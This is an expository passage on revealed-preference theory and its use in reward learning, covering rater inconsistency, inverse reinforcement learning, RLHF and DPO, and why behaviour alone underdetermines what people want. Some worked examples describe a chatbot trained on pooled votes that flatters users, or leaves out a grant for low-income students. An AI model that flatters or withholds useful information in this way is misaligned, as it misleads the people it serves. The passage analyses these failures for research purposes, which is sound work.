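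Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at scores instead of votes. In PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in about 17% of cases. Scores can't violate WARP directly because they aren't choices from a menu, but a system that turned them into a ranking would sometimes place one request above another with the same meaning.

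The less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores, by about 13 points on average, so these errors don't cancel out. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. It is unclear whether that makes the verdicts more accurate, since a consistent rater can still be too strict.

Agreement between raters varies widely with the task. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares AI-generated research ideas, two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one person picked a winner and the other called a tie. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between nine people rating 300 AI responses. None of the axioms requires two people to agree, so low agreement isn't evidence that anyone is inconsistent, though it is evidence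 against fitting one reward function to everyone's votes.

Researchers could test transitivity by looking for cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, checked whether AI judges' verdicts are transitive, but not whether people's preferences are. Their dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences, though many come from Reddit and Stack Exchange scores, which combine the votes of many people. A test on individuals needs the same person's votes on all three pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used datasets rarely even have the same person rate the same answer twice.

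Order effects also bear on WARP, because swapping two answers doesn't change the menu. In a classic experiment from 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason. Recent evidence on people reading AI answers is more limited. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters saw some pairs again in the opposite order and never changed their ratings by more than one point on a five-point scale, but they were judging how similar the answers were, not which was better. AI judges do worse, and *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that they kept the same verdict only 65% of the time when the answers swapped places.

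In the same benchmark, people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and AI judges did so in 64.9%. Preferring longer answers violates no axiom, since a ranking by length is transitive. It may not be a bias either, because longer answers often contain more of what people want.

Raters' explanations, even plausible ones, are weak evidence of why they chose an answer. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people picked the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice on a new page. On a fifth of the trials, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. They noticed only 9% of the swaps. One person, who had chosen between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as specific and accurate, although it was wrong. The page didn't show both answers side by side, and some participants may have noticed but kept quiet.

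### Consistent by rule of thumb

Suppose a shopper always spends half their money on coffee and half on tea, without thinking. They will pass GARP at any prices, because someone maximizing the number of coffees times the number of teas would buy the same bundles. The test can't distinguish this shopper from one who has weighed up every purchase.

People seem to use rules like this. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, about a quarter of participants stayed near the middle option whenever the two prices were similar. Of those who did this with risky accounts, 45% also did it when sharing money with a stranger, compared with 20% of everyone else. The researchers suspect that the two tasks prompted the same habit because their screens were similar, which could also partly explain why consistency in one task correlated with consistency in the other.

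People's choices can be consistent even when an arbitrary number influences how much they will pay, a pattern that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called "coherent arbitrariness" in 2003. They had students write down the last two digits of their social security number and then bid for products. Students with high digits bid about three times as much for a cordless keyboard as those with low digits, but students still valued the products sensibly relative to each other, generally bidding more for the keyboard than for a trackball.

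A chatbot user could do the equivalent by always voting for the longer answer without reading either one. This user would satisfy every axiom and make the same choice three days later.

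## Reward learning takes over the assumption, from 2000

While economists were testing how far people's choices fit a stable preference, computer scientists began to assume that those choices did, because reward functions were hard to write by hand. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving, where a programmer would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

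In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed watching someone who already does a task well and looking for a reward function under which their actions make sense. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, liken this to revealed preference, since both infer preferences from behaviour.

### One letter and three unknown rewards

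Suppose the user with the job application letter can send it as it is, or spend an evening fixing it and send it the next day. Let a be the reward for sending the rough letter, b the reward for sending the polished letter, and c the reward for an evening of fixing. A reward that comes a day later counts for 0.9 of its value, so the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The user fixes the letter and then sends it. That is worth c + 0.9b to them, and sending the rough letter would have been worth a. If the user behaves optimally, then

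c + 0.9b ≥ a.

Inverse reinforcement learning keeps every reward function that satisfies this inequality and discards the rest.

Larger problems work the same way. Ng and Russell proved that behaviour is optimal exactly when no one-off departure from it would pay. In their version, rewards belong to states (such as having a polished letter) rather than actions. Let R be the list of those rewards, P the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed behaviour, and Q the same table for some other action. The condition, for every other action, is

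(P − Q)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP)⁻¹R is the value of each state, meaning all the discounted reward that follows from it. The whole expression is how much more valuable the next state is, on average, if the person sticks to what they were doing.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition. If a, b and c are all zero, fixing the letter is as good as leaving it alone, and a zero reward likewise fits any behaviour in any other problem. Afriat's theorem avoids this by assuming that more is better. Inverse reinforcement learning can't make a similar assumption, because nobody knows in advance which states the person likes.

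Ng and Russell therefore suggested a rule of thumb: pick the reward function that maximizes the observed action's lead over the next best action, minus a penalty for large rewards. In the letter example, with rewards allowed between −10 and 10, a small penalty gives a = −10 and b = c = 10, which implies that the user loves fixing letters and hates sending rough ones. A penalty of 0.95 per unit of reward exceeds the 0.9 that a unit of reward tomorrow adds to the lead, so b drops to zero and the rule implies that the user has no interest in the polished letter.

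Even sensible-looking reward functions can differ on this. If a = 5, c = −1 and b = 10, the user dislikes fixing but wants a good letter to go out. If a = 5, c = 8 and b = 0, the user enjoys fixing and gets nothing from sending the result. In both cases, fixing is worth 8 and sending the rough letter is worth 5.

Ng, Harada and Russell had described the general pattern in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

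γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. Whatever someone gains by entering a state, they pay back on leaving it, so the best behaviour stays the same. Here, a potential of 10 for having a polished letter, and zero for everything else, adds 9 to c and takes 10 from b. That turns the user who wants a good letter into the user who enjoys fixing.

### Changing the circumstances

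The two explanations make different predictions when the situation changes. Suppose the deadline is so close that the user has only a 50% chance of finishing the corrections, and can send nothing if they fail. For the user who wants a good letter, fixing is now worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5, so they should send the rough letter, which is worth 5. Fixing is still worth 8 to the user who enjoys it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the general difficulty that reward functions that differ by a potential fit the recorded behaviour equally well but can predict different behaviour in a new environment.

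*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets an experimenter choose the environments. The experimenter first finds the states the person likes most and least by offering direct choices between states. The experimenter then offers each remaining state for certain against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the person is nearly indifferent. Suppose T is the best of three answers and F is the worst. If someone would swap the third answer, S, for a 90% chance of T and a 10% chance of F, but not for a lower chance of T, then S is worth 0.9 on a scale from F at 0 to T at 1. Direct choices between the three answers couldn't show this.

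Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only move the walls of a maze with 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best standard method's estimate of the reward was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

No number of such experiments can rule out a reward of zero everywhere. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to recover rewards, up to their units and zero point, only for people who aren't indifferent to everything.

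### Adding noise

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues instead assumed that people choose imperfectly. In their model, when actions have predictable results, the probability that a driver takes a route is proportional to the exponential of the route's total reward. This is the logit choice rule applied to whole sequences of actions. They fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called a later version of the method the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

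Economists had reached nearly the same mathematics by the late 1980s, but they explained the noise in people's choices differently. According to Rawat and Rust, economists assume that people always take their best option but have reasons the analyst can't see. In the AI version, people get some reward from varying their behaviour.

If the user's choices are noisy, the inequality becomes an equation. Suppose the user fixes such letters 75% of the time, and we set the noise scale to 1. Then c + 0.9b − a = ln 3, or about 1.1. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because that would predict 50%, but one equation isn't enough to determine a, b and c.

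Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that behaviour observed in a single environment never determines a unique reward function. For any values assigned to the states, some reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards, but the choice frequencies supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers.

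A second environment can supply the rest. If the user fixes the letter only 55% of the time when the deadline is close, then c + 0.45b − a is about 0.2. Subtracting this from the first equation gives b ≈ 2, and then c − a ≈ −0.7. So this user wants a polished letter, but enjoys fixing it less than sending it. We still can't find a and c individually, because the user receives exactly one of them on the first evening whatever they do. Cao and colleagues prove that if two environments differ enough, only a constant added to every reward remains unknown. Observing the user under two different discount factors can also leave only that constant unknown.

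They also note that there may be no reward function that fits both environments. The assumption of a stable reward can therefore be tested with two environments, just as WARP can be tested with a second menu. It can't be tested with only one environment if any reward function is allowed, because some function will always fit.

### From demonstrations to votes

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare pairs of video clips instead of giving demonstrations. Each clip lasted a second or two, and people picked the better one. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been difficult to demonstrate or describe in a formula.

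Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, set out the method, which nearly all later RLHF shares:

1. A neural network, the reward model, gives a number r to each moment of a clip, and the clip's reward is the sum. For chatbots, the "clip" is usually one whole answer.
2. The predicted probability that a voter picks x over y is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))), which is the Bradley–Terry model.
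3. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −ln(predicted probability) over all votes.
4. A second round of training pushes the robot or chatbot towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

If the reward model scores T at 2 and S at 1, it predicts that T wins 73% of the time. A vote for T then adds 0.31 to the sum in step 3, and a vote for S adds 1.31. Training therefore widens or narrows the gap between the scores until the predictions match the votes as closely as they can.

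This is a revealed-preference estimate because it uses each vote as evidence of an underlying value, just as Samuelson's followers used purchases. The network also has to score answers to new prompts, so it extrapolates to sets of answers nobody has voted on.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming that the voter answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

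In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model, which they called direct preference optimisation. In step 4, developers usually penalise a chatbot for drifting too far from the model they started with. Let p₀(x) be the starting model's probability of writing answer x, p(x) the trained model's, and τ the strength of the penalty. The best trained model under this penalty satisfies

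r(x) − r(y) = τ ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) − τ ln(p(y)/p₀(y)).

We can put the right-hand side into the formula in step 2 and fit the chatbot to the votes directly. This removes the reward from the calculation but keeps the same assumption about how people vote.

If every voter picks T over S, the best-fitting gap in reward is infinite, because any finite gap predicts some votes for S. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that direct preference optimisation then pushes the probability of S towards zero, however strong the penalty for drifting from the original model is set to be.

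### What the votes would have to satisfy

The vote model allows people to contradict themselves, which the economists' axioms do not, but it is stricter than the axioms in most other respects.

| What RLHF assumes | How WARP and GARP compare |
|---|---|
| Voters may reverse a choice, with fixed odds | WARP forbids reversals, except between ties where the person would take either option |
| Odds multiply from pair to pair (the product rule) | They require only a consistent order |
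| A wider gap in reward always means fewer reversals | They don't mention the size of gaps |
| The order and layout of the answers make no difference | They also assume this |
| One reward function covers all voters | They apply to one person at a time |
| The same function covers prompts nobody voted on | They restrict new choices but don't predict them exactly |

The GARP test shows an economist whether a set of choices is consistent with maximizing a utility function, but fitting a reward model includes no such test. If the votes form a cycle, the procedure still returns the reward function that fits them best, and a developer who doesn't compare its predictions with the votes won't notice the inconsistency.

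Developers have come to rely on other signals too. DeepSeek trained R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, on mathematics and programming problems where software could check the answers, and kept a reward model of human preferences for more general requests. OpenAI has described scoring its reasoning models' answers with another model that is given the relevant safety policy. Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude helps produce training data from a written constitution, including rankings of possible responses.

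Checking a proof with a program requires no theory of how people choose. But a developer who fits the same formula to an AI judge's rankings is estimating the judge's revealed preferences, and has to hope that they resemble the users'.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Knox and colleagues doubted that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because only the scrape incurs a penalty, but most people would surely prefer the second.

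They proposed that people judge clips by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = value of the starting state − (rewards in the clip + value of the final state).

Suppose the user who wants a good letter, with a = 5, c = −1 and b = 10, appears in two clips, each one evening long. In one the user fixes the letter, and in the other they send it rough. Sending has the higher summed reward, 5 against −1. But fixing has the lower regret, because it loses nothing (8 − (−1 + 0.9 × 10) = 0) while sending loses 3. If voters choose the clip with less regret and the system models them as adding up rewards, it will infer that fixing is more rewarding than sending, which repeats the error of treating a means to a good letter as a pleasure in itself.

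Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited votes between clips of behaviour always identify the best behaviour if the votes are based on regret, but can fail to do so in three situations if they are based on summed reward. First, votes without noise show which clip has more reward, but not how much more. Second, if tasks can end at different times, adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best without changing any vote between clips of equal length. For example, a robot that loses 1 per step gets the most reward by finishing quickly, but if it gains 1 per step it does best by never finishing. Third, if each clip is a single step, as with chatbot answers, the votes contain no information about the discount factor.

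The researchers collected 1,812 votes from 50 people on clips of a delivery van in a small grid of streets to see which model fits real people better. On votes held back from the fitting, the regret model gave the recorded vote a typical probability of about 57%, a modest improvement over 54% for summed reward and 50% for a coin toss. Both models led to near-optimal driving when there were plenty of votes, and the regret model helped most when votes were scarce. The volunteers had learned the rules and the money value of each event beforehand, but someone choosing between two pieces of tax advice may not know what the best answer would look like, and can't judge regret without knowing that.

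Skalse and Abate studied the problem more generally for demonstrations, asking how far a person can depart from the assumed model before the learned reward function is wrong even with unlimited data.

If the system assumes perfect choices, any departure from them removes the guarantee that it will find the best behaviour. The logit model still finds the best behaviour as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. But it is only sure to rank all the inferior behaviours correctly if it is wrong about nothing except the noise scale. Ziebart's type of model has the same limit on ranking.

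None of the three models can guarantee even the best behaviour if the system has the wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions lead to. Suppose a system assumes that the letter user discounts tomorrow at 0.5 instead of 0.9. It then infers from the same choice frequencies that b is about 3.6 instead of 2. If a developer uses that reward with the correct discount factor, and the user has a 30% chance of finishing in time, the system calculates that fixing the letter adds 0.9 × 0.3 × 3.6 ≈ 1.0 and subtracts 0.7, so fixing seems worthwhile. Fixing actually adds only about 0.5, so the user would rather send the rough letter.

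Skalse and Abate's theorems require exactly the right answer, but the two researchers suspect that a nearly correct discount factor gives a nearly correct result. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan studied small errors of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They found that a tiny bias in the worst possible place can make the inferred reward wrong by any amount. But they also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Better models of people are therefore worth having, though a developer who doesn't know a user's biases can't easily check that they are harmless.

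### Three groups of users and one reward model

The votes discussed so far could all have come from one person, but companies pool votes from thousands of people. Pooled votes can form a cycle even when each person's votes are consistent, as in the earlier example with three users.

Suppose that, of 100 users with a letter to send, 40 rank the answers S, F, T from best to worst, 35 rank them F, T, S, and 25 rank them T, S, F. Every pair of answers appears equally often in the comparisons. Then 65 users prefer S to F, 75 prefer F to T, and 60 prefer T to S. No reward function can reproduce this cycle of majority preferences.

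| Pair | Actual vote | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| S against F | S wins 65% | F wins 52% |
| F against T | F wins 75% | F wins 58% |
| T against S | T wins 60% | S wins 57% |

The best-fitting rewards are about 0.13 for F, 0.07 for S and −0.20 for T. They reverse the majority preference in two of the three comparisons. A chatbot trained to maximise this reward would flatter every user, although 65 of the 100 would rather have the short answer.

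The result also depends on which pairs the company shows. If it never shows F against T, the remaining votes contain no cycle, so they fit the model perfectly and give the order T, S, F, which is the exact reverse.

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained what happens in such mixtures in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They call anything that affects the votes but isn't in the data "hidden context", including who the voter is, what instructions they had and what mood they were in. They prove that if all pairs are equally common, the reward model ranks answers by average vote share, which is the Borda count again, whatever the hidden context is. Here the averages are 55% for F, 52.5% for S and 42.5% for T. F comes first because it beats T so heavily, even though it loses to S.

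The Borda count is a respectable voting rule, but few developers have deliberately chosen it, and it can neglect people with a lot at stake. In the researchers' example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and vote against answers about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, so the students who need it don't hear about it.

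Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something hidden divides the voters. They tried this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When they scored answers by the low end of the range, the reward model favoured harmful replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards) about half as often as an ordinary one did. In the letter example, a wide range for F would show the company that users disagree about praise, but it wouldn't show whether the person now asking is one of the 35 who want it most.

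## Telling wants from mistakes, 2007 to 2019

Consistency tests and allowances for random noise cannot separate what users want from a systematic habit, such as always taking the first answer on a list. Economists began looking for a way to separate the two in 2007, and AI researchers ran into the same problem a decade later.

### Choices that survive a change of frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed relying only on comparisons that hold in every frame. They count x as better than y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of the frame or what else is on the menu.

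Suppose a chatbot lists its answers in the order S, F, T on some days and T, F, S on others, and sometimes leaves one out. The table shows which answers two users would choose. One always chooses the first answer. The other prefers T to S and S to F, but reads only the first two answers and chooses the better one.

| Menu | Takes the first: order S, F, T | Takes the first: order T, F, S | Reads two: order S, F, T | Reads two: order T, F, S |
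|---|---|---|---|---|
| {S, F, T} | S | T | S | T |
| {S, F} | S | F | S | S |
| {F, T} | F | T | T | T |
| {S, T} | S | T | T | T |

P\* ranks nothing for the user who takes the first answer, because each answer is chosen over each of the others in one of the two orders. The user who reads two answers never takes F when there is an alternative, so P\* ranks both S and T above F. The company would most like to compare S with T, but P\* can't rank them because, in one of the eight choices, this user took S from a list that also contained T.

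P\* leaves so many pairs unranked because it never contradicts a choice. If someone chooses y from a menu in any frame, P\* ranks nothing on that menu above y. No rule could rank more pairs and keep this property. If P\* doesn't rank x above y, the person has chosen y at some point when x was available, so a rule that did would contradict that choice.

P\* also can't form a cycle, as long as the record covers every menu. If it ranked S above F, F above T and T above S, the user could choose nothing from {S, F, T}, because they never choose an answer when the one ranked above it is available. A company that shows only pairs has no record of a choice from all three, so its data can produce a cycle.

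Bernheim and Rangel suggest recovering more of the ranking by leaving out suspect choices, such as those where the person was wrong about what was on the menu. The user who took S from the full list had not read T, so that choice is suspect. Without it, P\* gives the complete ranking T, S, F. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that the person's other choices contradict. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, which doesn't show that they want to be run over.

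The choices alone don't show which ones to leave out. Bernheim and Rangel would use other evidence, including psychology and brain science, and a chatbot company might use a record of how far the user scrolled. Such evidence doesn't help with the user who takes the first answer. If they never read further, every choice they made from two or more answers is suspect, and leaving those out leaves no evidence of what they prefer.

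The analyst also has to decide which features belong to the option and which to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else chose for the person. If it would, it belongs to the option. A red car is still red if a planner picks it. Similarly, an answer keeps its tone if the company picks it, but it doesn't keep its position in a list the user chooses from, so position belongs to the frame. This test limits the redescriptions that could otherwise excuse any violation of property alpha, although analysts will still classify some features differently.

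By this test, the time of a choice is part of the frame. Suppose the letter user says at noon that they would like T that night, but takes F at midnight. One could trust the noon choice because the user is calm, or the midnight choice because the user feels how much comfort is worth only then. Asking the user which choice should count adds a third choice, which they also make at a particular time and in a particular mood.

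Following the more common choice wouldn't solve this either. The company decides how often to use each frame, so it could decide the result. People may also choose best in a frame that is rarely used.

### Removing an option to see whether anyone had noticed it

In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay studied people who notice only some of their options and choose the best of those. They found a way to infer people's preferences from how their choices change when an option disappears.

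Suppose a user takes S from {S, F, T} but T from {S, T}. Removing F changed their choice, so they must have noticed F on the full menu, and since they took S anyway, they prefer S to F. In general, x is revealed preferred to y if the person takes x from some menu but takes something else once y is removed. If x is revealed preferred to y and y to z, then x is also revealed preferred to z. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that nothing more can be inferred without further assumptions about attention.

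The inference assumes that removing an option the user hadn't noticed doesn't change which other options they notice. If the user had missed F, they would have looked at the same answers after it was gone, and S would still have been the best of them. The method also assumes that the user has one stable ranking without ties and makes no random errors. If they changed their choice by pressing the wrong button, the method would count that as evidence of a preference.

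The assumption about attention holds for someone who reads only the first two answers, or only the first page of search results. It can fail when an option people ignore takes up space. Suppose a user skips anything marked as sponsored, and a sponsored answer at the top of the screen pushes T out of sight. Without the sponsored answer, the user sees T and switches to it from S. Someone using the method would conclude that the user preferred S to the sponsored answer, which the user never read. The assumption can also fail when the menu itself conveys information, as it did for the diner who switched to steak on hearing about the snails.

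The method can explain some cycles, such as that of the user who picks S over F, F over T, and T over S, and then takes S from the full menu. They may rank the answers T, S, F but miss T whenever F is on the list, or they may rank them S, F, T but miss S when T is the only alternative. All the explanations that fit these choices rank S above F, but they differ on where T belongs. P\* also ranks F above T, which is wrong if the first explanation is correct.

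Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example in which P\* reverses a preference that their own method gets right. Suppose a shop sells four cereals, which a customer ranks from best to worst as muesli, oats, bran, flakes. The customer buys the best one in the first aisle and never visits the second. The first aisle has room for two cereals, and the shop always puts flakes and bran there if they are in stock. Oats and flakes come in boxes too big to share an aisle. Muesli goes in the first aisle only if space remains after the shop has placed the other cereals.

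The customer never sees oats when flakes are in stock, so they never buy oats then, and P\* ranks flakes above oats. But their other choices reveal that they prefer oats to flakes. When all four cereals are in stock, they buy bran, and when the flakes run out, they switch to oats, which reveals that they prefer bran to flakes. When the bran runs out too, they switch to muesli, which reveals that they prefer oats to bran.

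The example is a fair objection to using P\* on raw choices. But Bernheim and Rangel would treat a purchase as suspect if the customer didn't know the shop had oats. Leaving out all such purchases would remove the wrong ranking, because no choice between oats and flakes would remain.

Revealed attention can infer preferences only from inconsistent choices. If someone's choices satisfy WARP, removing an option they didn't choose never changes what they choose. An observer then can't tell whether they compared every option or looked only at the one they chose. The method also can't infer anything from votes between only two answers, because removing one leaves no choice to make. A company would need to offer the same user three answers on one occasion and two of the three on another, with little enough noise in the user's choices that a switch is unlikely to be random.

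### Whether there is a preference to recover

Economists and philosophers also disagreed about whether there is a preference behind someone's choices to recover.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that economics needs only data on choices. In their view, a utility function summarises what someone chooses and doesn't describe the brain, so evidence from the brain can't refute it. In a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib (2006), they illustrate this with the reverse case. If drug addicts' purchases satisfied SARP, it would be absurd to conclude that the brain has no separate systems for emotion and reasoning, because brain science doesn't address SARP.

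The economist Caplan replied that economic models do include assumptions about psychology, such as what probabilities people assign to events, and that psychologists can test these assumptions. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper (2009) argued that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because its theories have some content that no choice procedure can reveal.

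Gul and Pesendorfer's position is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict choices. A system can predict that people will pick the neatly numbered guide to washing a wool jumper without any account of their reasons, but it needs one to decide which advice to give.

Bernheim and Rangel agree that choices deserve respect in their own right, not as evidence of a hidden ranking, but they use other evidence to decide which choices to count. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim later argued that people probably don't already have an overall ranking in their heads. They combine the many parts of their experience into one judgment only when they have to, for example to make a choice or answer a survey.

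In 2012 Hausman, who had urged economists to give up the concept of revealed preference, defined a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. On this definition a preference is a judgement, so it can be mistaken. Hausman recommended "purifying" preferences, by removing the effects of flaws such as inattention and overconfidence, before using them as evidence of what is good for people.

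Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that purifying someone's choices would always leave a consistent set of preferences. They argue that the idea assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose decisions psychology distorts before the person acts on them. In one experiment they use as an example, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of \$3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted \$7.12 to give it up. Owning the mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't tell us whether \$7.12 is too high or \$3.12 is too low.

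Infante and his co-authors also imagine a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. A purifier would ask what Joe would choose with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. They call this improved Joe SuperReasoner. He knows how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, SuperReasoner makes no error by following his inclination towards whatever is at the front, so his choice can depend on the display just as Joe's does.

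If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues argue that this wouldn't be a ranking Joe already had.

The argument shows only that purification sometimes fails. Infante and colleagues accept that people who choose a more expensive tariff for the same electricity are making a mistake, because there is an objective ranking by price. Similarly, advice to boil a wool jumper is wrong whatever a chatbot user thinks of it, but whether the user prefers a warm answer or a brisk one may depend entirely on how the question came up that day. P\* can leave the warm and brisk answers unranked, whereas a reward model gives each of them a number.

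### Any reward function can explain any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a reward-learning system that assumes nothing about how people make decisions can't learn anything about what they want from their behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. It contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They also make the observer's task easier by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy.

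Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. The letter user who always takes F might therefore want praise and be good at getting it, want a job but be unable to resist praise, or want harsh criticism and choose wrongly every time.

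Behaviour restricts the planner only slightly. It rules out planners that could not produce the policy under any reward function, but every other planner would produce it under at least one.

Observing the person in more environments can resolve the ordinary ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every environment.

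Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function. Each pair predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, but none is a sensible account of what anyone wants.

| Planner | Reward function | What would be best for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward function and follows the observed policy | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what they already do |
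| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what they do |

To show how much harm a wrong guess could do, they use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a policy's regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy. If rewards can be anything between −1 and 1, then for any policy π that the system follows,

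max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

So whatever the system does, under some reward function its regret is at least half the largest possible. By the first theorem, that reward function also fits the person's behaviour.

We can see why by taking the reward function R with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, and its negative, −R. Whatever the system earns under R, it loses under −R, so its regrets under the two functions always add up to that gap, and at least one must be half the gap or more.

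For example, suppose R gives 1 to T, 0 to S and −1 to F. A system that always gives T has a regret of 0 under R but 2 under −R. If it always gives S, it has a regret of 1 either way, and no other answer has a lower worst case across these two reward functions. Most people would dismiss the idea that this user wants the worst answer, but a system with no assumptions about people has no grounds to do so.

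### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this principle, Occam's razor, would pick out the right planner and reward function. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has four steps:

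1. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy also contain it, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces it. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy.
2. A program for the policy needs only a short addition to produce any of the degenerate pairs, such as "ignore the reward function and do this". So the degenerate pairs are all about as simple as anything that fits.
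3. If we reverse the signs in both the planner and the reward function of a sensible pair, the result fits equally well and is about equally simple. But the person now wants the opposite.
4. A sensible pair is more complex than the policy, because it must also contain information about how far each of the person's choices falls short of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the degenerate pairs and the reversed pair for a broad class of programming languages. The last step of their argument is a conjecture. To support it, they point to experiments like the one in which students' social security numbers affected their bids. A full account of those bids would have to include how much of each was bias, and why the bias was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds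 when they hear an opposing argument. So a sensible pair would also have to specify whose idea of rationality it used.

This conjecture is open to doubt, because the shortest program for someone's behaviour might work by pursuing goals. The shortest description of a chess program's moves, for example, is probably the program itself, which searches for moves that lead to good positions. A table of its moves in every position would be vastly longer. If people are like this, a sensible pair could be nearly as simple as the policy, but so would the degenerate pairs and the pair with reversed signs. Occam's razor would therefore not pick out the sensible pair even if the conjecture were false. The conjecture is needed only for the stronger claim that simplicity counts against the sensible pair.

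Another possible objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In an invented language, the sensible pair could be the single character 0 and every other pair could take millions of characters. For any two languages, program lengths differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers take little code. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition. A language that made the sensible pair especially short would need facts about human wants built into it, so anyone who chose it for that reason would be assuming what they hoped to learn.

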